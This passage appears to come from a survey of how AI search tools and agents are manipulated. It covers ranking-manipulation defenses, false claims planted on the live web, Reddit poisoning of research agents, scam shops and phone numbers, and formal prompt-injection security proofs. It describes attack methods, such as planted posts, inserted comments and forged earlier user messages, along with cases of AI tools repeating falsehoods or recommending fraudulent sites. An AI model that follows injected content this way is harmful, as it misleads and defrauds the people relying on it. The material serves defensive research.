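SCI-Defense flags a listing when S reaches 0.55. If the strongest device scores 0.8, b is 0.59 and the software flags the listing whatever the other scores are. If all five devices score 0.5, S is 0.5 and the listing passes. The formula therefore catches listings that use one device forcefully but misses those that use several gently. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and for listings that claim to suit every need.

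A flagged listing drops to the bottom of the ranking, and the software records the reason so that the seller can appeal. With thresholds chosen on separate data, SCI-Defense caught 89.6 percent of CORE's arguments and 96.2 percent of its reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 5,754 original texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product or page into the top three. On web pages it caught only half of the arguments and 77 percent of the reviews, far fewer than on products.

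SCI-Defense wrongly flags only 1.2 percent of honest listings, but when manipulated listings are rare, most of the listings it demotes can still be honest. In a shop with 10,000 honest listings and 100 manipulated ones of the CORE type, it would flag about 120 honest listings and 93 manipulated ones. More than half of the false alarms came from the score for appeals to authority. Yu and colleagues found that removing this score would cut the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent without missing any more CORE attacks, but they kept it because they expect it to help against invented endorsements.

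Having a model paraphrase every listing neutrally before the ranker sees it harms honest sellers more than SCI-Defense does. In a smaller test by Yu and colleagues, paraphrasing pushed 4.0 percent of all the honest products out of the top three, while SCI-Defense pushed out 0.6 percent.

SCI-Defense does not judge whether a claim is true. It flagged 69.8 percent of rewrites with invented expert quotations but only 2.7 percent of those with added statistics and 2.1 percent of those with a confident tone. It caught less than 1 percent of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product. Missing these rewrites matters less than missing CORE would, because they moved products far less in the rankings. Yu and colleagues have a commercial interest in the detector, which the company TopCited.ai already uses.

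### GEO Defender and faithful rewrites

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the optimized page states the same facts as the original, so neither fact-checking nor searching for hidden commands helps. Its system, GEO Defender, trains a small ranking model on pairs of pages to rank the original above the optimized version. It also uses earlier successes and failures to write guidelines on which sources to rely on, and gives them to the model that writes the answer.

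The defense was tested against seven optimization methods. An attack counted as successful if the answer used the optimized page as a source. On average across five models, the defense cut the attack success rate from 50.3 to 6.2 percent. The rate fell from 45.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 52.9 to 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Adding a general warning about manipulated sources to the prompt reduced the average only to 47.0 percent.

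Li and colleagues estimated how much GEO Defender harmed honest sources by measuring the answers' use of unaltered pages as a percentage of its level when no optimized page was present. The figure was 94.1 percent with the defence and 87.8 percent without it, so honest pages as a group gained from it. This total doesn't show how often the system wrongly demoted individual honest pages, so it isn't comparable with SCI-Defense's 1.2 percent.

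The ideal success rate isn't zero, because some of the optimized pages would have earned a place in the answer in their original form. Li and colleagues define an attack by its malicious purpose, but their software analyzes only the text. It learns to demote optimized pages, whether the publisher wanted to deceive anyone or to present accurate information well.

### Three ways to sell a kettle

Suppose a small firm sells an electric kettle that boils quickly but is unusually loud. Its listing gives only the size and material, and the firm considers three replacements. The first gives the boiling time, noise level and guarantee length. The second accurately praises the boiling time but leaves out the noise. The third adds a review from an invented customer saying the kettle outlasted three named rivals.

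*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes four tests for separating legitimate optimization from manipulation. Applied to the kettle, they give these results:

| Test | Clearer description | One-sided description | Invented review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the facts and qualifications remain true? | Yes | The facts do, but a qualification is missing | No |
| Is the evidence genuine? | Yes | Yes | No |
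| Is the text free of commands to the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the commercial interest open, and the treatment of rivals fair? | Yes | Partly | No |

The first and third cases are easy to judge. The clearer description helps both the ranker and the buyer, even if the firm wrote it only to rank higher, and the invented review deceives both. The one-sided description is common in advertising, but it fits Schlichtkrull's definition of an attack by content, which includes misleading omissions. A shopper can look elsewhere for complaints about noise, but a ranker that reads only the ten listings can't, unless the assistant also searches for independent reviews.

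Existing filters separate acceptable listings from manipulative ones differently. SCI-Defense flagged only 1.7 percent of rewrites that improved style without adding claims, so it would probably accept the clearer description. It would probably flag the invented review, but it would treat a real customer's enthusiastic comparison in much the same way. It would be unlikely to flag the one-sided description, because detecting the omission requires information about how loud the kettle is.

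Sellers seem to lose little visibility by giving an honest, balanced account of their products. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 rewriting styles by measuring a rewritten page's share of the answer when five pages competed. A balanced presentation lowered that share from 20.0 to 19.4 percent with one model and raised it from 20.2 to 21.0 percent with another. Listing pros and cons raised it with both. However, the paper's own optimizer, which gained the most visibility, also moved furthest from the original text. It scored 4.9 for faithfulness, compared with 8.3 for pages that had not been rewritten. The score measures departure from the original, so it doesn't prove that the additions were false, but it suggests that a seller who optimizes only for visibility will be tempted to go beyond the facts.

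### Competition or attack?

There is a good case for treating optimization as ordinary competition. Sellers have always written their own descriptions, and a ranker needs those descriptions to rank products. If a true and well-organised text beats a true but muddled one, the ranker gives too much weight to presentation, but the seller hasn't lied to anyone. Jin and colleagues present CORE partly as a remedy for small businesses, whose products the search engine often places too low for the ranker to recommend. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that strict filters may penalise small publishers who describe their products legitimately, though lax filters favour companies that can produce text in bulk.

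Writing product listings to win AI rankings can be considered an attack because it works against what the shopper asked for. Someone who delegates a choice to an assistant wants the product that suits them best, and the ranking becomes less useful for that when a listing moves up through wording alone. The shopper may also never see the text that decided the ranking. Conventional advertising is recognisable as advertising, but the assistant presents its recommendation as its own judgement. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that commercial influence can enter an answer's evidence and reasoning without disclosure. They call for clear labelling, outside audits and better ways to contest an answer.

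Neither side has shown whether buyers end up with worse products, which would settle the dispute. Nimase and colleagues used every item in their lists as a target, good or bad, so a product that rose in their rankings was not necessarily a worse choice for the buyer. CORE provides somewhat better evidence of harm, because it promoted products that Amazon's search had placed last, often to the very top. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that agents' biases can lead shoppers to pay more or get lower-rated products, and that a seller's AI agent could gain substantial market share by editing a product description.

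The most defensible rule for sellers is one against false claims. A shop can forbid invented reviews and statistics and punish sellers who use them, as it could before AI. It has much weaker grounds for punishing sellers who make true statements in a style that ranks well, and it would do better to make the ranker give style less weight. The assistant still has to find out what a one-sided description leaves out.

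### What happens when every seller optimizes

Only one seller can rank first, so the benefits of a method that works shrink as others copy it. Puerto and colleagues tested this with up to ten sellers using the same rewriting method. Early adopters rose in rank, but the average gain fell steadily and approached zero when every seller used the method. Even with a single adopter, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

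Sourirajan and colleagues at the bank Capital One tested a page against four competitors, varying how many of the competitors optimized from none to four. The share of a page that nobody had rewritten fell from 20.0 percent to an average of 18.0 percent across these levels. When all four competitors optimized, a page rewritten in any single style won less than the 20.0 percent it would have had if nobody had optimized. The team's own optimizer reads the competing pages before choosing a style. Its share also fell as more competitors optimized, but more slowly than any other method's, so its lead grew.

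Suppose five pages each get 20 percent of an answer. If one adds statistics, its share rises to about 23 percent in these tests, and the other four fall to about 19 percent on average. If the other four then add statistics too and all five gain equally, each returns to 20 percent despite the work of rewriting. Each is still under pressure to keep the new text, because a page that went back to its old text would lose share to the rest.

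Puerto and colleagues cite earlier work by Nestaas and colleagues that found the same trap, a prisoner's dilemma, among sellers who plant hidden commands against one another. When all five sellers copy the same tactic, none gains an advantage over the others, but the effect on buyers depends on what the sellers add. Accurate boiling times and noise levels help buyers choose, while invented reviews deprive them of a source of information that used to be useful.

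## False claims planted on the live web

Most experiments on false documents put the attacker's text directly into the material a model reads. On the live web, a false claim first has to get past a website's moderators and into a search engine's results, where it competes with other pages on the subject. Even so, deployed AI search tools have cited an invented engineering method, repeated a fictitious competitive-eating title and recommended fraudulent shops.

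### An invented protocol and ten search tools

The best evidence is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a study of ten AI search tools by Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University (2026). Four of the tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok) mainly serve the English-language web, and the other six mainly serve the Chinese-language web. In March 2026 the researchers asked each tool 120 questions to learn which websites it cites. In April they published 27 articles on cited sites that let ordinary users post.

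Nine articles described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for fuel tanks in low gravity, and credited it to an institute that does not exist. Nine took a side on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The other nine promoted an invented keyboard. Each article contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer.

| Subject | Tools that cited an article within a week | Answers citing an article, after a tool's first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail, after a tool's first citation |
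|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that all four English-web tools cited the concept and that the other subjects mostly went uncited. That is accurate for the first test, in which only Perplexity, of the four, cited an article on programmers and none cited the keyboard. Planted posts were more successful in a second test, for which Liu and colleagues invented ten more subjects, including a toy, a theme park and a snack shop, and published three posts on each. Within a week, at least one tool had cited or repeated the posts for nine of the ten subjects, and 32.4 percent of all 2,100 answers cited a planted post. The exception was a storage box whose name the tools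 apparently misread. DeepSeek cited nothing in either test.

A tool can cite an article without repeating its false claims. After first citing the protocol, Grok repeated an invented detail in 53 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 10 percent and Google AI in 6 percent. Perplexity cited an article in 37 percent of its answers but never repeated a detail. The study did not measure whether answers endorsed the details they repeated, so some may have expressed doubt.

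### The choice of website

Liu and colleagues also wrote matching pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site the tools often cited and the other on a site the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool cited one. A self-hosted blog was still uncited a week after 40 posts.

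Many of the sites these tools cite most are easy to post on. On average, 8.2 of each tool's ten most cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. The researchers tried to open accounts and publish on 22 sites, and at 15 of them both steps were easy or moderately difficult. Reddit was harder, because many communities require "karma" (points earned from other users' votes) and readily delete posts.

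Citations rose from 24 with one article on a favoured site to 128 with 20. The researchers used a different invented subject for each number of articles, which may explain part of the rise. They deleted the original 27 articles after eleven days, but ByteDance's Doubao kept citing the deleted protocol articles for the remaining four days of the test.

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote an invented imaging technique, and the company published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. A single purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

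### Thirteen words in a Reddit thread

An attacker can also add a comment to a page that agents already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this at Cornell with 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling an internet contract. They used three open-source research agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, an older model. For each subject, they chose the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. Their software then inserted about 13 words recommending an invented business or product into that page's excerpt in the search results, so they posted nothing online.

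| Agent | Altered text reached the agent | Reports naming the invented item | Same, counting only runs the text reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's summary gives the rates in the last column, but the middle column is a better guide to an attacker's chances. Even the middle column's rates may be too high for a real comment, because the test assumed that the search engine would include the planted words in its excerpt. A second test avoided this assumption by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, three threads per subject. The planted text made up less than 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, but the invented item still appeared in 18 to 31 percent of reports. Neither test required the text to get past human moderators.

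404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the research as showing a weakness in the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either company's products, because that would have meant publishing false material, but they did count the sources each product cites. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent in OpenAI's Deep Research, so the attack probably has far fewer chances to work on OpenAI's product.

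The agents accepted some fabrications more readily than others. When the planted text reached them, they named a fictitious roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the agent, and a fictitious cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent.

Reddit moderators report real attempts of this kind. One told 404 Media about a thread in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice on cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After others had replied, the user added a link to the app. The moderator suspected the app's makers were behind it and deleted the thread. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, with an invented compound planted in the search excerpts. The compound appeared in 10 percent of the reports.

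### A hot-dog title and other stunts

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a competition that did not exist. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the page took him 20 minutes. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Germain's single page succeeded where 40 posts on the Fudan researchers' blog had no effect, probably because his site was already established with search engines.

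The search marketer Lily Ray invented an update to Google's ranking software and described it in a handful of AI-written posts. AI Overviews and Perplexity presented it as fact within 24 hours, according to *I watched an SEO fake a Google update* (Bernstein, 2026). Reddit users made up a story that US Vice President Vance had bitten President Trump and given him rabies, and supported it with fake posts, screenshots and a sham website. AI search tools accepted that story too, according to *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026).

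These stunts show that the method can work on deployed products, but not how often it works, because a reporter whose false page had no effect would have had no story to publish.

### False support numbers and fraudulent shops

Someone who asks an assistant for an airline's telephone number may get a fraudster's number instead, and may then give card details to someone posing as airline staff. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that fraudsters had planted false numbers for Emirates and British Airways on hacked government and university websites and on open services such as YouTube and Yelp. News reports in September 2026 described false customer-support numbers under the name "Dark Sourcery".

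The Cornell measurements suggest why such questions are exposed. Of the 11 subjects, cancelling a Comcast or Amazon service had the most user-written pages that came up for more than one question. With STORM, there were 48 such pages for Comcast and 36 for Amazon. A fraudster who adds a phone number to one of those pages can reach people who phrase the question differently.

False contact details can also mislead a professional. Elliott (2026) recounts in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* how a real company's fictional website fed Google's AI answers and made him think he had missed something major in his reporting. The telephone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage firm also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's practice. An agent that searched for a number before passing it on could notice that it was also listed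 for other businesses, but not if the fraudster had used a new number.

Podqi, a brand-protection company, produced the most detailed count for shops. It asked three chatbots about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy a brand and whether it had regional websites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Some of these sites impersonated existing or defunct retailers, and others sold imitations. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, also found ChatGPT recommending copies of defunct brands' websites that were built to steal bank details.

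Aurascape and Podqi sell protection against the problems they report, and Podqi mostly asked about situations where fake shops are likely. The two university studies provide independent evidence that planted text can reach AI answers, but neither counted real scams. Liu and colleagues avoided financial subjects so as not to harm anyone. Podqi's percentages are shares of answers, not of shoppers who were defrauded, and some shoppers will have recognised a fake shop before paying.

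### Why subjects with few pages are easiest to capture

A data void is a search term that returns little or no reliable material. Data voids help attackers at several stages.

The planted page faced little competition in the search results because hardly anyone had written about journalists who eat hot dogs. A page about laptops would compete with thousands of others. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's record of search interest in the hot dog topic was a flat line.

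The page also matches the question closely, and models favour documents that do. An attacker who invents a name can use the exact words people will later search for.

Finally, the model finds nothing that contradicts the page. Nobody had heard of the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so nobody had published an article saying it does not exist. Fact-checking software would find no refutation, and a vote among documents would count only the attacker's. The safest answer would be that the only sources are a few recent posts on sites where anyone can publish.

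A month-long test with an invented brand fits this explanation. The magazine Search Engine Land published material about the brand from March 2026 and tracked five AI search systems. According to Searchless' *Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?*, 96 percent of the brand's visibility came from questions that already named it. The brand dominated answers about itself but barely appeared in answers about its market. The invented keyboard may have done badly for the same reason, since its name was new but there are many other keyboard reviews. Liu and colleagues caution that their subjects also differed in other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of earlier coverage.

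A data void can exist within a very popular subject. Many websites cover Google's ranking updates, and news outlets worldwide cover the US president, but none had written about the fictitious update or the fictitious bite.

Attackers can sometimes influence AI answers even on subjects that many websites already cover. The marketer Lawrence Hitches published a list of the best search-marketing agencies in Sydney and included his own site. Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions* reports that his site appeared in AI answers about the city's best agencies within two weeks. However, Hitches already worked in search marketing, which gave him an advantage over an invented agency.

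The Cornell attack works best on widely discussed subjects, because the attacker adds a comment to a popular page instead of creating a new page to compete with it. It reached the agents most often on subjects that people discuss a lot on Reddit and social media. It never reached them on weight-loss supplements, where few user-written pages recurred in the results and health authorities' websites probably filled them. An attacker who publishes a new page is therefore better off choosing an obscure subject.

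### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims to AI developers, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims the network had spread. They repeated the false claim in about 33 percent of 450 answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was influencing chatbots by flooding the web, a practice some researchers call "LLM grooming".

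Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found that 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation. Eight percent referred to websites in the network, usually with a note that the material was unverified or disputed. They argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable outlets have published little on the question.

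Part of the gap between 33 and 5 percent comes from how the questions were chosen and worded. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network was known to have spread, and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as a propagandist who wanted help spreading it. A chatbot that writes the requested propaganda has failed a safety test, but it may not have learned the claim from a Pravda website, because other Russian outlets published many of the same claims.

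Links to the network are better evidence of its influence, and the two audits' results are much closer on this measure. NewsGuard found links to the network's false stories in 56 of 450 chatbot answers, or about 12 percent, compared with references in 8 percent of answers in the academic audit. In both audits, chatbots sometimes retrieved these sites, but the results differ far more on how often the chatbots then repeated a false claim.

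Missing information explains why an unreliable site can appear in an answer, but it does not rule out manipulation. The Fudan researchers deliberately created an information void and filled it. A network that publishes millions of articles a year will also be the first or only source on many minor claims, even if no one planned it. Testing the stronger claim, that volume alone changes what chatbots say about well-reported events, would require comparing widely covered and thinly covered claims from the same network. If voids are the main cause, new reporting by reliable outlets should push the network's sites out of the answers.

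Other governments have paid for similar campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes how an advertising firm used nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government to build a website for a fake American think tank. The site published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. That output shows an intention to influence chatbots, but it is not evidence that their answers changed.

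### What companies have done

**Spam rules.** Since 2024, Google's search rules have prohibited mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, but one experiment suggests that such rules only partly protect AI answers. In March 2026 a marketer spent about $50 to generate more than 50,000 pages of invented statistics and put them on a site with no real organisation behind it. *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM*, a report on the French website Developpez.com, says that Google soon dropped the site from its results but ChatGPT continued to draw on it. By then, more than 330 other websites had linked to the site, including those of Shopify and DHL, and removing the original pages would not correct any figures these companies had copied.

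Reddit told 404 Media that it has systems to detect coordinated manipulation and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. It gave no figures on how well these measures work. Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, said moderators can hardly tell a planted restaurant tip from an honest one. One community, r/biohackers, banned all discussion of peptides, even by honest users, after promotional posts became overwhelming.

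**Source selection.** OpenAI's Deep Research cites almost no user-written pages, though Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this results from its search, its choice of sources or its citation rules. They tested a complete ban by blocking eight user-content platforms in Co-STORM, which stops any attack through those platforms. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, while an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still describe the ban as harmful, because the score is not very sensitive to the loss of first-hand experience.

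More selective filters did worse. A filter for unnatural wording failed, as it had against fluent product listings. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a manipulated report closely resembled the clean one on the same question.

How some companies choose sources may add to the risk. Doubao took 25.9 percent of its citations from sites connected to its owner ByteDance, and Baidu's Wenxin took 24.4 percent from Baidu's own sites. Wenxin's most cited source, Baijiahao, accepts articles from the public.

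When ChatGPT showed risky sites in Podqi's test, it warned about them in 24 percent of cases, more often than the other two chatbots did. The test did not measure whether shoppers heeded the warnings.

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten companies. The companies behind ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future development. Courts may add some pressure. A German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews display, according to 404 Media.

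## Attempts to define the threat formally

The experiments described so far each used their own test of success, such as a payment, a recommendation or a planted answer. With a formal definition of the threat, a designer could prove that a defence stops every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has tried. Researchers have proved such results for injected commands that leak private data. False or slanted content is harder to cover because the definition has to specify what the agent should have believed.

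The most developed attempt is PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), which Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey presents in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. It covers agents that commit to a plan before they read any untrusted content.

### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is the classical standard for keeping secrets. It divides a system's inputs into secret and public ones and specifies an observer. A system has the property if any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to that observer. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data. The public inputs include the emails and web pages that an attacker writes. The attacker is also the observer and sees the messages the agent sends them.

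A useful agent has to violate noninterference. Suppose Alice's assistant answers meeting requests by sending her availability. The reply differs depending on whether she is free on Tuesday or Thursday, so a stranger who asks for a meeting learns something about her calendar, as Alice intends. Costa and colleagues reject noninterference for FIDES on similar grounds. Under noninterference, once their agent had called a tool that might read confidential data, it could no longer call any tool whose effects outsiders can see. They use a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which restricts the direct copying of data but does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

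The same idea applied to untrusted content would require that nothing an outsider writes can change what the agent does. That would rule out useful work such as comparing two airlines.

Declassification relaxes noninterference by listing what the system may release. Someone has to write that list for each task, and the list describes what the agent may disclose rather than what an injection adds.

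### Relative security

Dongol replaces the list with a comparison between the real agent and an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor (software that allows or refuses each tool call), but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. If the reference agent would leak the same information, the leak is part of the task; otherwise, the injection caused it. Dongol adapted the method from research on Spectre, an attack on processors that run instructions before determining whether they are needed. The reference in that research is a processor that runs every instruction in order.

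Two runs of an agent, r₁ and r₂, leak the difference between two secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, when

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

- Sec(r) is the secret data that the agent reads in run r.
- Act(r) is everything the attacker supplies in that run.
- Obs(r) is everything the attacker sees.

An agent leaks a pair of secrets when the attacker does the same thing twice, sees different results, and can therefore tell the secrets apart. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair that the real agent leaks, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may send the reference agent a different email from the one that worked on the real agent.

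The result for Alice's calendar depends on this allowance. An attacker emails the assistant a command to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. The attacker now knows whether Alice is free on Tuesday or Thursday. The reference agent would ignore the command, but it would send the same calendar in reply to a genuine meeting request. Because the attacker could have learned the same thing by requesting a meeting, the assistant is relatively secure, even though it did something Alice had not authorised.

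Suppose the assistant also holds a password-reset code, which could be 4471 or 9038, and an injected command makes it add the code to its reply. No email can make the reference agent send the code, because the plan doesn't include sending it. The real agent therefore reveals which of the two codes it holds when the reference agent would not, so it is not relatively secure.

The allowance can be too generous. For example, a plan might let a stranger guess a four-digit code and learn only whether the guess was right. If an injection makes the agent send the whole code, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess would have told them apart. But the reference agent reveals only one yes or no per run, while the injection reveals which of 10,000 codes is correct. Dongol therefore also defines uniform relative security, in which the attacker's input to the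 reference agent cannot depend on the secret. The agent in this example does not meet this stricter definition.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan and every wording of the attack, under these conditions:

1. The fence covers every tool that an injected command can call, and nothing gives those tools back later in the run.
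2. Each injection causes a single tool call, not a program of several steps.
3. The model obeys injected commands on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing depends on neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses.
4. The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that go through, but not their timing or any refusals. The comparison covers only runs in which equally many calls reach the attacker between one untrusted text and the next.
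5. The run ends. For an agent that runs in an endless loop, the theorem also requires that the model cannot go on obeying forever.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it and the reference agent waits. Both then take the next planned step, so the attacker sees the same messages from each. The theorem also assumes that attackers cannot write to the sources the plan trusts, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders can't be one of them.

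Restrictions on the agent must be in place no later than its first read of untrusted content. In one test case, the agent reads an email, then withdraws its sending tool, and only then reads a secret. It can still leak data it remembers from an earlier session, because a command injected through the email may take effect before the tool is withdrawn.

If sending is one of the tools a fence withdraws, the agent also can't reply to the email after reading it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same ability. Even a useless monitor that refused every call would therefore pass the test.

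Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small test agents. The whole work takes about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Claude Code helped to generate the proofs. Some of the verdicts concern familiar defences:

| Defence | What the injected command does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves the use of a tool | Sends private data before the approved reply goes out | Leaks |
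| The user approves the exact message | Can send only a message identical to the approved one | Secure, unless the attacker can see the timing |
| The agent may send one message per run | Uses up the limit by sending the reset code first | Leaks |
| The same limit, with the planned message sent before the agent reads the email | Attempts to send a message, which the monitor refuses | Secure against injected messages |
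| Software marks untrusted text as data | Gets a worst-case model to obey the marked text | Leaks, unless the model respects the marks |

Each test agent isolates one mechanism, so these verdicts cannot be used to certify any product. They are still a practical reason to ask users to approve exact messages rather than tools.

### What the reference agent cannot reveal

PlanTERS is about leaks of private data. Dongol explicitly leaves out hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without leaking anything. Hijacking can still seriously harm a company, for example by making the agent send a payment to the wrong account.

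The limits are clearest for agents that separate the planner from a quarantined model. In that design an injection cannot add a tool call. Dongol writes that it "can only make an answer wrong", and the plan then uses that answer. PlanTERS counts this as a failure only if the answer reveals private data, so a wrong date for a meeting would not count. In one test case, the quarantined model reads the user's private notes along with an attacker's email and quotes the notes in a reply. Labelling the notes as private and blocking any message based on them prevents the leak, but it also blocks the legitimate reply. In another case, the plan sends a 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both values are public and pass the label check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes and so reveal one bit of information about them.

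PlanTERS's comparison of the real agent with a reference agent does not detect plain falsehoods. This follows from the definition but is not one of the paper's own results. PlanTERS represents the model's response to commands by a function called a parser, which decides whether a text contains an instruction. The reference agent is the real agent with a parser that never finds one. If the model correctly treats a forged invoice as an invoice, neither agent's parser finds an instruction, and both agents take the same steps. PlanTERS also treats the model's intended work, such as deciding whether an email is a meeting request, as part of the plan that the two agents share, so both make the same mistakes in that work.

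When Nadia's seller falsely marks the bicycle as delivered, for example, both the real agent and the reference agent pay. Even a lie that extracts private data can pass, because both agents give Alice's calendar to a stranger who pretends to want a meeting.

One could define the threat by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that never believes a false claim. The comparison would reveal the harm from a forged invoice, but the definition would have to specify which claims are false.

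### The same text in two worlds

An honest text and a fraudulent one can be identical. If an invoice from Acme asks for payment into a new account, Acme may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have copied its invoice word for word. An agent that decides from the invoice alone must pay in both cases or in neither. Better training does not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases.

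Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a more general version, in which the agent can also check some things. They write the agent's observation in a state of the world w as

O(w) = (z(w), u(w))

where z(w) is the evidence the agent has verified and u(w) is everything it has not. Let w⁺ be a state in which an action is appropriate, and w⁻ a state that an attacker can bring about in which it is not. If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), the agent must act with the same probability p in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of blocking the legitimate action is 1 − p. The two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

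One example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that cannot check the approval and pays 80 percent of the time will pay 80 percent of the false requests and refuse 20 percent of the true ones. A stricter agent would pay fewer false requests but refuse more true ones.

How often such an agent is wrong depends on how common the attacks are, so the theorem doesn't mean it is wrong half the time. If 99 of 100 such requests are honest, an agent that always pays is wrong once and an agent that always refuses is wrong 99 times. The better policy also depends on the cost of each mistake. If wrongly refusing a request costs £5 in extra work and paying a false one costs £900, refusing all 100 would cost £495 and paying them all would cost £900. Refusing is then cheaper, even though nearly every refusal is a mistake.

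The theorem also applies only if two states are indistinguishable to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that every real system has such states. They also take as given the rule that determines which actions are appropriate. If the agent could check with a trusted service whether the department head had approved the refund, its observations in the two states would differ and the theorem would no longer apply. They argue informally that the problem will persist, because an attacker can keep inventing new contexts while each verification method covers only some kinds of claim.

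Their experiments show how poorly filters handle claims of authority. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause said that the recipient's email assistant had permission to act. In the other, it was a neutral remark. Two versions of the Prompt Guard filter scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The emails in each pair are worded differently, so this result is not an instance of the theorem and shows only that these filters respond to the wrong features of the text.

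In another test, an attacking model rewrote emails until an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message its user had not authorised. This worked in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. Most often, the attacking model forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the thread. The assistant could have checked the user's sent folder and found no such message. Many of these attacks therefore succeeded because of a missing check, not because the false content was impossible to distinguish from the truth.

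### What each workable definition adds

Since the text alone cannot settle the matter, any workable definition has to assume something more. The existing proposals make four kinds of assumption:

| Assumption | What the definition can require | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has set limits on actions, such as label rules or limits for each branch of a plan | The agent stays within the limits, whatever it believes | Cause harm within the limits |
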